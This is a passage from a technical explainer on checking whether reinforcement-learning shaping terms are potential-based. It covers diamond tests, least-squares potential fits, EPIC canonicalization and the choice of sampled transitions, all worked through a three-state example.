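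A learned F will usually have gaps well above rounding error, so the tester has to decide how much they matter. The swapping argument limits their combined effect. On a diamond-complete graph, turning one infinite route into another takes at most one diamond at the first step, two at the second, and so on, each discounted. If no curl exceeds ε, two infinite routes from the same state can therefore differ by at most ε/(1 − γ)². That is 100ε at γ = 0.9 and 10,000ε at γ = 0.99, where gaps of 0.001 could in principle add up to 10. The limit can be very loose. For the faulty term in the running example it is 20, while the largest real difference is about 1. Even so, when γ is close to 1, small individual gaps are not enough to show that the total difference is small.

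A brief search found no published code for the diamond test, and Jenner and colleagues report no experiments with it. How well it works on learned shaping terms is therefore unknown.

### Logs and continuous states

If the tester cannot call F and has only a log of past transitions, they can merge all the transitions into one graph and search it for diamonds. The two steps of a route can come from different episodes, because F depends only on the transition itself.

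The log must record F separately from the base reward, or the tester must be able to subtract the base reward. Otherwise a failure may come from the base reward rather than the shaping. If F changed during training, the entries should also come from the same version of it. Even then, a competent agent's log may contain few diamonds, since the agent tends to take the same good route every time. In the running example, an agent that never waits at A produces a log without A→A, and we have seen that no diamonds remain without that transition.

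In continuous state spaces, such as the positions and speeds of a robot, two routes almost never end in exactly the same state, and even a small distance between their end states may hide a fault. If two two-step routes from s end in z and z', a correct term gives sums that differ by γ²[Φ(z) − Φ(z')]. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the potential changes by 10 per metre. End points a centimetre apart then produce a gap of about 0.1. A term that leaves out the discount γ produces the same gap when the routes share an end state but their middle states are a metre apart, so the tester could not tell a correct term from a faulty one.

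If we can call F, we can avoid this by choosing the start, the two middle states and the end ourselves so that the routes meet exactly, though some of the transitions may be physically impossible. If we only have a log, it is probably better to fit a potential to all the transitions at once, because a fitted function can use nearby states even if no state recurs.

The closest published algorithm works in this way. In *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics*, Zhang, Tang and Lan (2026) train a neural network to represent a potential and measure how much of a signal on the transitions it fails to reproduce. Their signal is the temporal-difference error rather than a shaping term. This error is the difference between an agent's value estimate for a state and the reward plus the discounted value estimate for the next state. They use stored transitions,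 including some from tasks with continuous states.

Zhang and colleagues also checked the method on states arranged in a ring. When the rewards were exact discounted differences of a potential, the remainder fell to numerical zero. When they changed the reward on one edge, the remainder settled at a positive value. Under discounting, some potential always fits the rewards on a single cycle, so their ring presumably had other transitions as well. Their method applies the discount to the state the agent leaves, u(s') − γu(s), whereas shaping applies it to the state the agent enters, so the discount would have to be moved before the method could test F.

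## Fitting a potential and measuring what is left

Fitting a potential works even where few routes meet. The tester searches for the one potential that best reproduces F on all the transitions at once, then measures what it fails to explain. The usual measure is the weighted sum of squared errors,

J(Φ) = Σ w(t) [F(t) − γΦ(s') + Φ(s)]²

where the sum runs over the transitions t = (s,a,s') and each w(t) is a positive weight. The expression in square brackets is the residual r(t). On a finite graph, F is potential-based exactly when the best Φ makes J zero.

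### Solving for the potential

Suppose we raise Φ slightly at one state s. The residual rises by the same amount on every transition out of s, and falls by γ times that amount on every transition into s. At the best fit, no such change can reduce J, which gives one equation for each state:

(sum of w·r over transitions out of s) − γ × (sum of w·r over transitions into s) = 0.

A transition from s to itself appears in both sums. Statisticians call these conditions the normal equations. Jenner and colleagues derive the same expression from vector calculus. They divide the left-hand side by a positive weight for the state and call the result the *divergence* of r, which they interpret as reward flowing out of s minus discounted reward flowing in. The normal equations therefore require the residual to have zero divergence at every state.

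Since F is the residual plus the gradient of Φ, taking the divergence of both sides gives

div(grad Φ) = div F.

The operator on the left, which takes the gradient and then the divergence, is the *discounted Laplacian*. With N states, the equation gives N linear equations in N unknown potentials. The state weights divide both sides equally, so they do not affect the fit.

The solution is unique if γ is below 1 and every state lies on some loop. To see why, let D be the difference between two best-fitting potentials. Both potentials have the same gradient, so D(s) = γD(s') on every transition. Following a loop of n steps back to s gives D(s) = γ^n D(s), so D(s) must be zero. If some state lies on no loop, several potentials may fit equally well, but they all leave the same residual.

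### The fit to the faulty term

In the running example, the faulty term omits the discount and has the values 0, 1, −1, 1 and −2. We give every transition a weight of 1. At A, the outgoing values add up to 1 and the incoming ones to −3, so the divergence is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The same calculation gives −0.9 at B and −2.9 at C, and the equations are

−2.63Φ(A) + 1.8Φ(B) + 0.9Φ(C) = 3.7

1.8Φ(A) − 2.81Φ(B) + 0.9Φ(C) = −0.9

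0.9Φ(A) + 0.9Φ(B) − 1.81Φ(C) = −2.9

The solution is about −0.68 for A, 0.35 for B and 1.44 for C.

| Transition | Faulty term | Fitted potential-based part | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→A | 0 | 0.068 | −0.068 |
| A→B | 1 | 0.989 | 0.011 |
| B→A | −1 | −0.957 | −0.043 |
| B→C | 1 | 0.947 | 0.053 |
| C→A | −2 | −2.048 | 0.048 |

We can check the zero divergence at C, where 0.053 comes in and 0.9 times as much, 0.048, goes out.

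The squared residuals add up to about 0.0116, while the squared values of the faulty term add up to 7. The designer's potentials of 0, 1 and 2 would have left squared residuals totaling 0.05. The fitted potentials are all roughly 0.6 lower, which adds a nearly constant bonus to every transition and removes most of the average error.

The largest residual is on A→A, where the faulty and correct terms agree. The fit spreads the error from a fault over neighbouring transitions, so a large residual doesn't reliably identify the faulty line of code.

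### Why no potential can shrink the residual further

The residual is *orthogonal* to every potential-based term. For any potential Ψ, if we multiply r by γΨ(s') − Ψ(s) on each transition and take the weighted sum, the coefficient of each Ψ(s) is minus the left-hand side of the normal equation for s, which is zero. Jenner and colleagues give the general result for finite graphs in their Theorem 7, which is that every reward function splits in exactly one way into a potential-based part and a part with zero divergence, and the two are orthogonal.

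The squared sizes of the potential-based part and the residual add up to the squared size of F, as with the sides of a right-angled triangle. In the example, 7 splits into 6.988 and 0.012. Adding another potential-based term to the residual increases its squared size by exactly the squared size of the added term. The residual is therefore the smallest term that differs from F by potential shaping. It is also the only such term with zero divergence, which is their Corollary 9.

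Adding a potential-based term to F changes the fitted Φ but not the residual. The fit is therefore a form of canonicalization, and we can compare two shaping terms by comparing their residuals. EPIC replaces the fit with a closed-form formula, but may evaluate F on impossible transitions. Jenner and colleagues prove that two residuals are never further apart than the two original terms, when both distances are measured with the same weights. If a neural network's output is close to some potential-based term, its residual is no larger than its distance from that term.

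### A tiny residual can pay for an endless loop

In the example, the squared residual is 0.17% of the squared size of the faulty term, but without squaring, the residual is 4% of the term's size. A report should at least state which ratio it uses, because the squared ratio can make the residual seem harmless, especially next to a figure like "99.8% potential-based".

Neither ratio measures the effect on the agent. The faulty term and its residual differ only by potential shaping, so R + r and R + F have the same optimal policies. One lap of A→B→C→A earns 0.011 + 0.9 × 0.053 + 0.81 × 0.048, or about 0.097 of residual, and an endless run of laps earns 0.36. Staying at A earns −0.068 per step, or −0.68 in total. Circling therefore earns 1.03 more than staying, which is the full advantage it had under the faulty term. That was enough to make the agent circle forever when the base reward for staying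 at A was 0.05.

The ratio becomes even more misleading as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, the same mistake leaves a squared residual of about 0.0001 out of 7, a hundred times smaller than before, but endless circling still earns about 1 more than waiting. This is because the error per step is ten times smaller, but the effective horizon is roughly ten times longer.

The largest residual divided by 1 − γ is a better number to report. If no residual is larger than ε in size, the discounted residuals along an endless route add up to at most ε/(1 − γ) in size, and the totals for two routes from the same state can differ by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). In the example this limit is 1.35, which is not far above the true difference and much tighter than the limit of 20 from the diamond test. A tester can compare it with the base reward the agent would lose by choosing the wrong policy. An average of squared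 errors gives no such guarantee, because an agent can repeat forever a transition that has little weight in the average.

### What the weights change

With exact arithmetic and positive weights, the total is zero only if every residual is zero, so changing the weights cannot turn a failure into a pass. The weights do change which potential fits best and the size of the measured residual.

Suppose the weights come from the log of an agent that usually takes the long loop, so that each transition on the loop has weight 1, while A→A and B→A each have weight 0.01. For any single cycle, there is a potential that fits it exactly. The one that fits this loop misses the other two transitions by about 0.10 and 0.11, which gives a weighted squared error of 0.0002. The best fit therefore has an error of at most 0.0002, compared with 0.0116 under equal weights. Changing the weights doesn't change the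 shaping term, and circling still beats waiting by 1.03.

Jenner and colleagues keep the weights explicit because equal weighting has no clear meaning in a continuous space. A sample spread evenly over a robot's speeds, for example, is not spread evenly over its kinetic energies. They also require positive weights, so anyone who wants to ignore a transition has to explicitly remove it from the graph.

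### How much a potential can explain by chance

A potential Φ has one adjustable number for each state. On a graph with N states and E transitions, if the best Φ is unique, the potential-based terms form an N-dimensional subspace of the E-dimensional space of shaping terms. The residual lies in the remaining E − N dimensions, one for each independent check in the discounted cycle test.

If F were random noise of equal variance on every transition, an equally weighted fit would still explain a fraction N/E of F's squared size on average. This fraction is 60% for the running example, but 25% for a 20 × 20 grid with four moves per cell, which has 400 states and 1,600 transitions. Explaining 70% of F's squared size may therefore be good evidence of a potential on one graph and almost no evidence on another. The fit also hides part of an isolated fault. Averaged over the transitions where the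 fault could be, the potential absorbs N/E of the fault's squared size.

Zhang and colleagues ran a test on a ring of 10 states where the agent can move either way, which makes 20 transitions. They added 0.1 to the reward on one of them. All 20 transitions are equivalent by symmetry, so a fit with equal weights absorbs exactly half of the squared error of 0.01 and leaves 0.005.

When data is sparse, a table of potentials can fit any shaping term with zero residual. Consider a log of one run that never visits a state twice. It has T transitions and T + 1 states, so we can choose any potential for the last state and work backwards with Φ(s) = γΦ(s') − F, matching every value in the log. Adding more runs from the same starting state doesn't help if they share no other states, because we can choose each run's last potential so that they all agree at the start. Logs from robots with continuous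 states are very similar to this. Before interpreting a small residual, the tester should count the distinct transitions and the distinct states, since repeats of the same transition add no checks.

However, a fit can use checks that diamonds don't cover. Without the transition A→A, the running example has no diamonds, but the best fit to the faulty term still leaves a squared residual of about 0.006.

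### The undiscounted decomposition and noisy data

Jenner and colleagues' discounted decomposition and the related one by Zhang and colleagues both build on the Hodge decomposition on graphs, in which γ is 1. The Hodge decomposition splits any set of edge values into differences of a potential and a cyclic part whose inflow equals its outflow at every node. In a connected graph with N nodes and E edges, the cyclic part has E − N + 1 dimensions, one for each independent check at γ = 1.

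Xing (2026, *Attention Limited Reward Learning*) applied this decomposition to votes between pairs of language models on the website Chatbot Arena. The value on each edge is the log odds that voters prefer one model to the other, and a potential assigns each model a score. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 32 models and 74 pairs, which leaves 43 dimensions for cycles.

The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared size of the data. Votes are noisy, so some cyclic part would appear even if every model had a true score. To estimate how much, Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best-fitting scores. The simulated cyclic share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in one simulation in twenty, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the 4.2%.

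A shaping function that always returns the same value for the same transition needs no such simulation, and any residual clearly above rounding error is evidence that the term is not potential-based. But if the shaping values come from people rating the agent's moves, or from a log that adds noise, Xing's procedure is a sensible one to follow. The tester would fit a potential, add realistic noise to the fitted term many times, and see how often the resulting residual is at least as large as the observed one.

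Xing also warns against repairing a shaping term by keeping only its fitted part. Suppose the log odds favour A over B by 1, A over C by 1 and B over C by 5. With equal weights, the best-fitting scores are 8/3 for A, 10/3 for B and 0 for C, so the fit ranks B above A even though A wins both of its comparisons. A shaping term repaired this way would be potential-based, and therefore safe, but its hints could favour the wrong option.

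### Potentials from neural networks

When there are too many states to list, a tester can train a neural network to output Φ, minimising J by gradient descent. If the network is too simple to represent the true potential, it leaves a residual even when the shaping term is correct, which is a false alarm. A network flexible enough to give each recorded state its own value behaves like the table above and can hide any fault.

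Held-out transitions help with the second problem. In the running example, we can fit the faulty term with zero error on A→B, B→C and C→A alone. The fitted potential predicts 0.10 for A→A, where the faulty term gives 0, and −0.89 for B→A, where the faulty term gives −1. For the correct term, both predictions would be exact. The held-out transitions should connect states that also occur in the training data, because otherwise the error partly measures how well the network extrapolates the potential to unfamiliar states.

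To address the first problem, the tester can fit the same network to a correct term built from a known potential of similar complexity, and to a copy of that term without the discount. If fitting leaves similar errors in both cases, the result for F provides little evidence. This can easily happen at γ = 0.99, where omitting the discount changes the term by only 1% of the potential.

Gleave and colleagues tried this kind of fit at scale, as a baseline for EPIC. Their Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) distance compares two rewards by rescaling the first and adding whatever potential-based term brings it closest to the second. It then divides the remaining distance by the distance from the second reward to the nearest potential-based term. With squared errors, this divisor is the square root of the smallest J. The divisor is the useful part for testing a single shaping term, because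 the full NPEC distance from the zero reward to any term that isn't potential-based is 1 by definition.

On a 3 × 3 grid they could solve the fit exactly, and the distances were reasonable. In a simulated task where a point moves along a line towards the origin, they fitted a neural network by gradient descent and got a distance of 0.58 between a sparse reward and a shaped version of it. The distance should have been 0, and the maximum possible is 1. (The formula they print for the shaped version omits the discount, but the EPIC distance below 0.001 suggests that the two rewards are equivalent or very nearly so.) In two harder tasks with simulated robots, the estimates often exceeded the maximum of 1.

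The fit was slow as well. The paper's main text gives 31 hours for the comparisons in the point task, while its appendix lists 29,769 seconds, or about 8.3 hours. Even the lower figure is twice the paper's estimate of the time needed to train agents on the same rewards.

Part of the difficulty probably comes from the discount. A network must shift its whole potential by −100 to produce a constant bonus of 1 at γ = 0.99. Gleave and colleagues added a separate constant to their model to make this easier, and found that gradient descent converged reliably only if this constant and the scale started close to their best values.

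Zhang and colleagues prove that, for their own fit, the measured residual approaches the true one as the amount of data grows, provided that the network can represent the potential well enough and the optimiser finds the global minimum. The NPEC results show that these two conditions can be hard to meet. Zhang and colleagues also propose logging the residual throughout training as a warning signal, which would suit a shaping term that keeps changing.

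They fit the temporal-difference error r + γV(s') − V(s), which is the reward r shaped with the agent's value estimate V as its potential. If they projected this error onto terms of the form γu(s') − u(s), the residual would be the same for every V. Their theory discounts u(s) instead of u(s'), and the version they describe for their experiments uses the undiscounted difference u(s') − u(s). On the running example with equal weights, the undiscounted version would give the faulty term a squared residual of 0 and the correct term 0.03.

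They also warn that random transitions leave a residual even when V is exact, because each temporal-difference error depends partly on chance. A potential-based shaping term leaves no such residual, since it equals γΦ(s') − Φ(s) on every transition.

Gradient descent can only overestimate the smallest J on the transitions it uses, so a large residual may reflect poor optimisation. If the tester can call F, it takes little computation to compare its discounted sums along two routes of equal length, with the same start and end states, near the large residuals. If the sums differ, F is not potential-based, however badly the network was trained.

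## Canonicalizing the term with EPIC

When we fit a potential to a shaping term with a neural network, poor training can make a correct term look faulty. The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) of Gleave and colleagues needs no training because it replaces the fit with averages of F over random states and actions. But F must have a sensible value for any pair of states, including pairs the agent can never visit in succession.

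### The formula

Choose a distribution over states and a distribution over actions. Draw two states S and S' independently from the state distribution, and an action A from the action distribution. The canonicalized term is

C(F)(s,a,s') = F(s,a,s') + E[γF(s',A,S') − F(s,A,S') − γF(S,A,S')]

where E is the average over the random draws. Each part has its own job:

- F(s,a,s') is the value we are testing.
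- γF(s',A,S') is the discounted value of a jump from s' to a random state. If the potential of s' rises by 1, F(s,a,s') rises by γ and this part falls by γ.
- −F(s,A,S') subtracts the value of a jump from s to a random state. If the potential of s rises by 1, F(s,a,s') falls by 1 and this part rises by 1.
- −γF(S,A,S') is the same number for every transition. It removes what the potentials of the random states have left behind, along with any constant bonus.

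It helps to write m(s) for the average value of a jump from s to a random state, and M for the average of m over all states. The formula then becomes

C(F)(s,a,s') = F(s,a,s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM.

The given action a appears only in F(s,a,s'), so if F differs between two actions that lead from s to the same s', C(F) differs by the same amount.

### Why potential shaping cancels

The formula is an average over diamonds. Let X and Y be two independent random states, and take the diamond with the routes s→s'→Y and s→X→Y. Its curl is

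F(s→s') + γF(s'→Y) − F(s→X) − γF(X→Y).

Averaging this over X, Y and the random actions gives C(F). If F is potential-based, every diamond has zero curl, so C(F) is zero.

The proof by Gleave and colleagues substitutes the potential-based form directly. Write Φ̄ for the average potential of a random state. The four parts of the formula are then

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

γ[γΦ̄ − Φ(s')]

−[γΦ̄ − Φ(s)]

−γ[γΦ̄ − Φ̄]

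and they add up to zero. Since C is linear, adding a potential-based term to any reward leaves its canonicalized version unchanged.

The proof requires S and S' to have the same distribution. In the diamond, X is both where one jump lands and where the next one starts. If the distributions differ, what remains is γ times the difference between the average potentials of S and S' (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025, *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*).

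### Reading off the potential

The converse holds when γ is below 1. Suppose C(F) is zero for every action and every pair of states. Rearranging the short formula gives

F(s,a,s') = m(s) − γm(s') + γM.

Now set

Φ(s) = −m(s) − γM/(1 − γ).

Then γΦ(s') − Φ(s) equals m(s) − γm(s') + γM, which is F. So F is potential-based, and its potential can be computed directly from the averages.

Suppose the three states in the running example are equally likely. The correct term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) has jump averages of 0.9 from A, −0.1 from B and −1.1 from C, so M is −0.1. The last part of the formula for Φ is 0.9 for every state, and the formula returns the original potentials of 0, 1 and 2.

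The potential Φ(s) is minus the expected discounted total of F from s in an environment that moves the agent to a random state on every step, regardless of what it does. The first step contributes m(s) and each later step contributes M before discounting, so the total is m(s) + γM/(1 − γ). We found the potential of a conservative term in the same way earlier, but could use any infinite route from s.

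The argument applies to each transition separately, so if C(F) is zero on some set of transitions, F is potential-based on that set. But F can be potential-based on every transition the agent can make and still have a nonzero C(F), because the averages in C(F) also include F's values on impossible transitions.

At γ = 1 (no discounting), a zero result shows only that F is a difference of potentials plus the constant M, so we must also check that M is zero. For example, a nonzero constant bonus c gives c + c − c − c = 0 but is not potential-based.

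### The omitted discount

The faulty term Φ(s') − Φ(s) has jump averages of 1 from A, 0 from B and −1 from C, and M is 0. On B→C the canonicalized value is therefore 1 + 0.9 × (−1) − 0 − 0 = 0.1. In general it is

(1 − γ)(Φ(s') − Φ̄)

which is −0.1 for every transition into A, 0 for every transition into B and 0.1 for every transition into C.

We can get the same result more quickly by writing the faulty term as the correct term plus (1 − γ)Φ(s'). Canonicalization removes the correct term, leaving only the excess, which depends only on the next state. For any such reward g(s'), every jump average equals the overall average ḡ, so the formula reduces to g(s') + γḡ − ḡ − γḡ, or g(s') − ḡ. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses this simpler form when it compares goal rewards with rewards from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image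 matches a text.

When γ is below 1, C(F) differs from F only by potential shaping, so it is a residual that affects the agent in the same way as F. Staying at A earns −0.1 per step, or −1 in total. The long loop earns 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.009 per lap, or about 0.03 in total. Following the loop is again worth 1.03 more than staying.

The least-squares residual is the smallest such residual, and C(F) is larger. C(F) averages to zero over random jumps out of each state, whereas the least-squares residual has zero divergence. For the faulty term, with all nine pairs of states weighted equally, the squared size of C(F) is 1.81 times that of the least-squares residual. However, computing C(F) doesn't require solving any equations.

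Only five of the nine pairs are transitions the agent can make, so the uniform averages also use F on A→C, B→B, C→B and C→C. A state distribution that always returns A avoids this, because the averages then use only transitions into A, which the agent can enter from every state. The canonicalized faulty term becomes 0.1 on A→B, 0.2 on B→C and 0 on the other three transitions. These values match the gaps we found in the two diamonds. Because A has potential 0, they also equal the differences between the faulty and correct terms. Many environments have no state that the agent can enter from every other state, but if there is one, for instance because the agent can reset at any time, it is an obvious choice.

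### Why the Pearson distance fails on F alone

EPIC was designed to compare two rewards. It canonicalizes both, evaluates them on transitions drawn from a *coverage distribution*, and computes their Pearson correlation ρ. The *Pearson distance* is then

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated values, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for perfectly opposed ones. It doesn't change if you add a constant to either reward or multiply either by a positive number. Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC is a pseudometric, meaning it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality but can be zero between two different rewards, as it is between R and any shaped version of R.

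The distance between F and the zero reward can't be used to test F, because it is undefined. The zero reward is still constant after canonicalization, and the formula for correlation then divides by a standard deviation of zero. Comparing F with a term known to be potential-based fails for the same reason, since both canonicalized terms are zero if F is potential-based too. In practice, a program may return an error, or it may correlate two sets of rounding errors and report a meaningless distance.

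It is better to measure the size of C(F) directly. One option is the root mean square over the sampled transitions, which is 0.082 for the faulty term over all nine pairs. If γ is below 1, a constant bonus is potential-based, so we can also use the standard deviation, which ignores any constant in C(F).

The two measures agree if C(F) has mean zero. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) prove in *STARC* that it does when the coverage distribution draws states, actions and next states independently from the distributions used for canonicalization. EPIC then equals half the distance between the two canonicalized rewards after each has been scaled to size 1. They note that this equivalence does not hold when the coverage distribution is different. For example, over the five possible transitions with equal weights, the faulty term has a mean of −0.04, a root mean square of 0.089 and a standard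 deviation of 0.08.

### Comparing R with R + F

Computing the EPIC distance between the base reward R and the shaped reward R + F also avoids the undefined correlation. If F is potential-based, this distance is zero, as long as C(R) is not constant.

A zero distance between R and R + F doesn't prove that F is potential-based. By linearity, C(R + F) = C(R) + C(F), so the correlation is also perfect if F is a copy of R. Adding that copy to R is harmless, but the copy isn't generally potential-based. The distance therefore tests whether R and R + F are equivalent up to scale, while the size of C(F) tests F alone.

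The distance also depends on how large F is relative to R, because a large C(R) hides a small C(F) in the sum. In the running example, let the base reward be r for staying at A and 0 for everything else, and let F be the faulty term throughout. With equal weights on all nine pairs, the results are:

| r | Size of C(F) ÷ size of C(R) | EPIC distance from R to R + F | Optimal behaviour at A under R + F |
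|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.0008 | Stay |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.09 | Stay |
| 0.05 | 4.4 | 0.88 | Circle forever |

A tester with a threshold of 0.001 would pass the faulty term when r is 100 and reject it when r is 1, although the fault is the same in both cases. The distance could still be informative if the base reward is final, since the fault matters less when R is large, but it would be wrong to report the distance as a property of F.

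The ratio in the table divides the standard deviation of C(F) by that of C(R) over the same transitions, which is a reasonable normalization. Adding a potential-based term to F or R doesn't change the ratio, and the ratio is zero when F is potential-based on those transitions. When the ratio is small, the EPIC distance is at most about half of it. If C(R) is constant, the ratio is undefined, and the tester should report the size of C(F) on its own.

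Two other normalizations are less useful. Dividing the size of C(F) by the size of F would let a designer hide a fault by adding a large potential-based term, although this ratio helps in judging whether C(F) is just rounding error. The STARC metrics of Skalse and colleagues divide each canonicalized reward by its own size and leave zero at zero. This avoids the undefined case, but on F alone it gives size 1 to every term with a nonzero C(F), even if the fault is tiny or the term is correct and C(F) is only rounding error.

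We can't tell from these ratios how much reward the agent can lose. For that we need a regret bound, which requires further assumptions about the transitions.

### Estimating the averages from a sample

We can't average over every state in a large state space. Gleave and colleagues draw one batch of transitions from the coverage distribution and a separate batch of N state-action pairs (x,u) for the averages. They estimate m(s) as the mean of F(s,u,x) over the N pairs, and M as the mean of these estimates over the N states in the batch.

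If F is potential-based, canonicalizing it with any batch gives zero on every transition, apart from rounding error. In that case, the estimate of m(s) is γΦ̄ − Φ(s), where Φ̄ is now the mean potential of the batch. The same batch mean appears everywhere in the proof, so everything cancels as before and sampling adds no error. Even a batch with a single state works, as when we used only A.

The cancellation depends on using the same batches throughout. Suppose we draw a batch of N starting states and a batch of N next states. For a correct term, the leftover is γ times the difference between the two batches' mean potentials. If potentials have standard deviation σ, this is typically around γσ√(2/N), or 0.044σ for γ = 0.99 and N = 1,024. If we drew fresh batches for every transition, this noise would be more than four times as large as the standard deviation produced by a missing discount,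 which is only about 0.01σ. If we use the same two batches for all transitions, the leftover is constant, so it doesn't affect the standard deviation, though it still affects the root mean square.

Estimating −γM takes N² evaluations of F, and Gleave and colleagues leave it out because the Pearson distance ignores constants. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel, 2022) makes the same point. It estimates the averages from 1,024 samples and uses the EPIC distance to choose which of a robot's pretrained skills best suits a new task. But code written for EPIC can give the wrong answer for a root mean square if it leaves out −γM. In the running example, this omission gives the correct term a value of −0.09 on every transition, which is slightly larger in magnitude than the 0.082 for the faulty one. Using the standard deviation also solves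 this problem.

Sampling affects which faults we can detect. If the batch contains only A and the sampled transitions are A→A, B→A and C→A, the canonicalized faulty term is zero on all three. This result is correct for those transitions, since the faulty and correct terms are equal on every transition into A. They differ only on A→B and B→C, which are not in this sample.

The guarantee against false alarms also assumes that F is potential-based on all the pairs the averages use. A formula in code usually meets this condition, but a neural network may give poor values on pairs unlike its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) makes this objection to EPIC. Suppose a network reproduces the correct term everywhere except on the impossible transition C→B, where its output is 0.3 too high. With uniform averages, the canonicalized value on C→A becomes −0.13,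 which is larger in magnitude than anything the missing discount produces. Gleave and colleagues show that an error on one transition affects the averages less when its action and next state are less likely, and they recommend broad distributions for this reason.

Exact cancellation is an advantage over methods that have to estimate expected returns. Skalse and colleagues tested one such method on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. They compared a reward with a randomly shaped version of itself and got an estimated distance of about 0.9, although the true distance was 0. The estimate for the reversed reward was about 1.7. They suggest that the error arises because the method adds up absolute values, which makes all the noise positive. The estimates still ranked the rewards as expected, but they could not show whether a distance was zero.

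### Tests on hand-designed rewards

Gleave and colleagues checked EPIC on rewards whose relationships they knew. On a 3 × 3 grid, they compared a reward called Sparse with Dense, a rescaled and shaped version of it. The exact EPIC distance between the two is 0, although they look quite different when plotted.

Two other rewards on the grid, Path and Cliff, have an EPIC distance of 0.27 even though they have the same optimal policy when moves always succeed. If the agent may slip, the optimal policy for Cliff takes a longer route to avoid a large penalty. The rewards could therefore look equivalent after training without slipping, while EPIC detects a difference that matters under other dynamics.

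"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" tests EPIC in PointMass, a task where an agent accelerates along a line towards the origin. It compares a sparse reward with an equivalent shaped version, once with a penalty for effort and once without. With 32,768 sampled transitions and another 32,768 samples for the averages used in canonicalization, the estimated distance was below 0.001 for both pairs. A rougher estimate, with 4,096 samples of each kind, took 17 seconds for 25 comparisons.

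We shouldn't expect the computed Pearson distance to be exactly zero, because the square root in its formula magnifies rounding error. An error of 0.0000001 in the correlation becomes a distance of about 0.0002. This is another reason to measure C(F) directly when looking for small faults.

The printed formula for the shaped PointMass reward lacks the discount, but the code probably included it. If the code had omitted it, then at γ = 0.99 a hundredth of the variation in the agent's distance from the origin would remain after canonicalization. The EPIC distance could then stay below 0.001 only if the agent's distance from the origin varied by no more than about a tenth of a unit, which is the width of the goal region.

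### Why correlating episode returns fails

A simpler baseline, *episode return correlation* (ERC), skips canonicalization. It computes each episode's return under both rewards and takes the Pearson distance between the two sets of returns. ERC gave a distance of 0.56 for one of the equivalent pairs in PointMass.

This happens because the shaping terms in a long discounted episode telescope, changing its return by −Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the starting state. If every episode starts in the same state, this change is constant and doesn't affect the correlation. In PointMass the starting state varies, so the change differs between episodes.

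In the running example, suppose the base reward is 1 for staying at A, and the agent always goes straight to A and stays there. Its returns are 10 from A, 9 from B and 9 from C. The correct shaping term, with potentials of 0, 1 and 2, changes these to 10, 8 and 7. If the three starting states are equally common, the ERC distance is 0.17. With potentials of 0, −1 and −2, the returns become 10, 10 and 11, and the distance is 0.87. Both shaping terms are potential-based, so the distance should be 0 in both cases. Gleave and colleagues note that shaping can give ERC arbitrary values when the starting state varies.

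A tester who has only episode returns can reduce the problem by comparing episodes that start in the same state. If the episodes are short or end in different states, the discounted potential of the last state, γ^T Φ(s_T), must also match across episodes.

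## Which transitions the test samples

Matching the first and last states of episodes makes their returns comparable, but the comparison covers only the transitions in those episodes. Every other test has the same limit. In the running example, if the base reward is 0.05 for staying at A and 0 for everything else, the best policy goes to A and stays there. A log of its behaviour contains only A→A, B→A and C→A, and the faulty term, which omits the discount, looks correct on these three. But an agent that trains with the faulty term circles A→B→C→A forever, and the log contains only the C→A transition from that loop.

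### Two sampling choices

A tester using EPIC chooses samples at two steps. The state and action distributions used for canonicalization determine which values of F are averaged. The coverage distribution determines the transitions on which the tester then examines the canonicalized term C(F).

Unless F is potential-based on every pair of states, poor distributions for canonicalization tend to cause mainly false alarms, while a poor coverage distribution tends to cause mainly misses, as with the log above. The false alarms occur because one bad value of F can enter the averages for many transitions.

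With uniform averages, the canonicalized faulty term is −0.1 on all three transitions in that log, so its standard deviation is 0 but its root mean square is 0.1. The root mean square gives a hint of a fault because the averages include values of F from outside the log. Gleave and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case where a state is missing from both distributions, its reward has no effect on the EPIC distance.

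They also prove a bound that shows what the coverage distribution needs to contain. Let D be the EPIC distance between two rewards, and suppose an agent follows the optimal policy for one of them but we judge it by the other, R. The return it loses is at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the size of R. The number K must be large enough that K times the coverage probability of each transition is at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition at any given time. If an agent starting at A is certain to go to B, and A→B makes up 1% of the coverage distribution, K must be at least 100. If A→B is missing, no K is large enough and the bound gives no guarantee.

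A uniform distribution over all transitions always satisfies the condition, but K can then be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. In practice, the tester needs to cover the policy that is optimal for R + F, but usually doesn't know that policy before training.

### Learned rewards under three kinds of rollout

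Gleave and colleagues tested how much the choice of transitions matters in PointMaze, a simulated task in which an agent moves a point mass around a wall to a goal. They used synthetic data based on the true reward to learn four rewards, one by regression on reward labels, one from preferences between trajectories, and two by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. They also wrote a fifth reward, Mirage, to defeat the test.

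They estimated each reward's EPIC distance from the true one using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that switched between the two with probability 0.05 at each step. The table gives the distances multiplied by 1,000.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 |
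| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 |

The first row compares the true reward with itself, so it shows the error of the estimate. The four learned rewards keep the same order in every column, and no distance changes by as much as a factor of two. The NPEC distance, which fits a potential by gradient descent, was much less stable. Under random rollouts, the state-only AIRL reward's NPEC distance from the true reward was 96 times the preference reward's, but under expert rollouts it was only twice as large.

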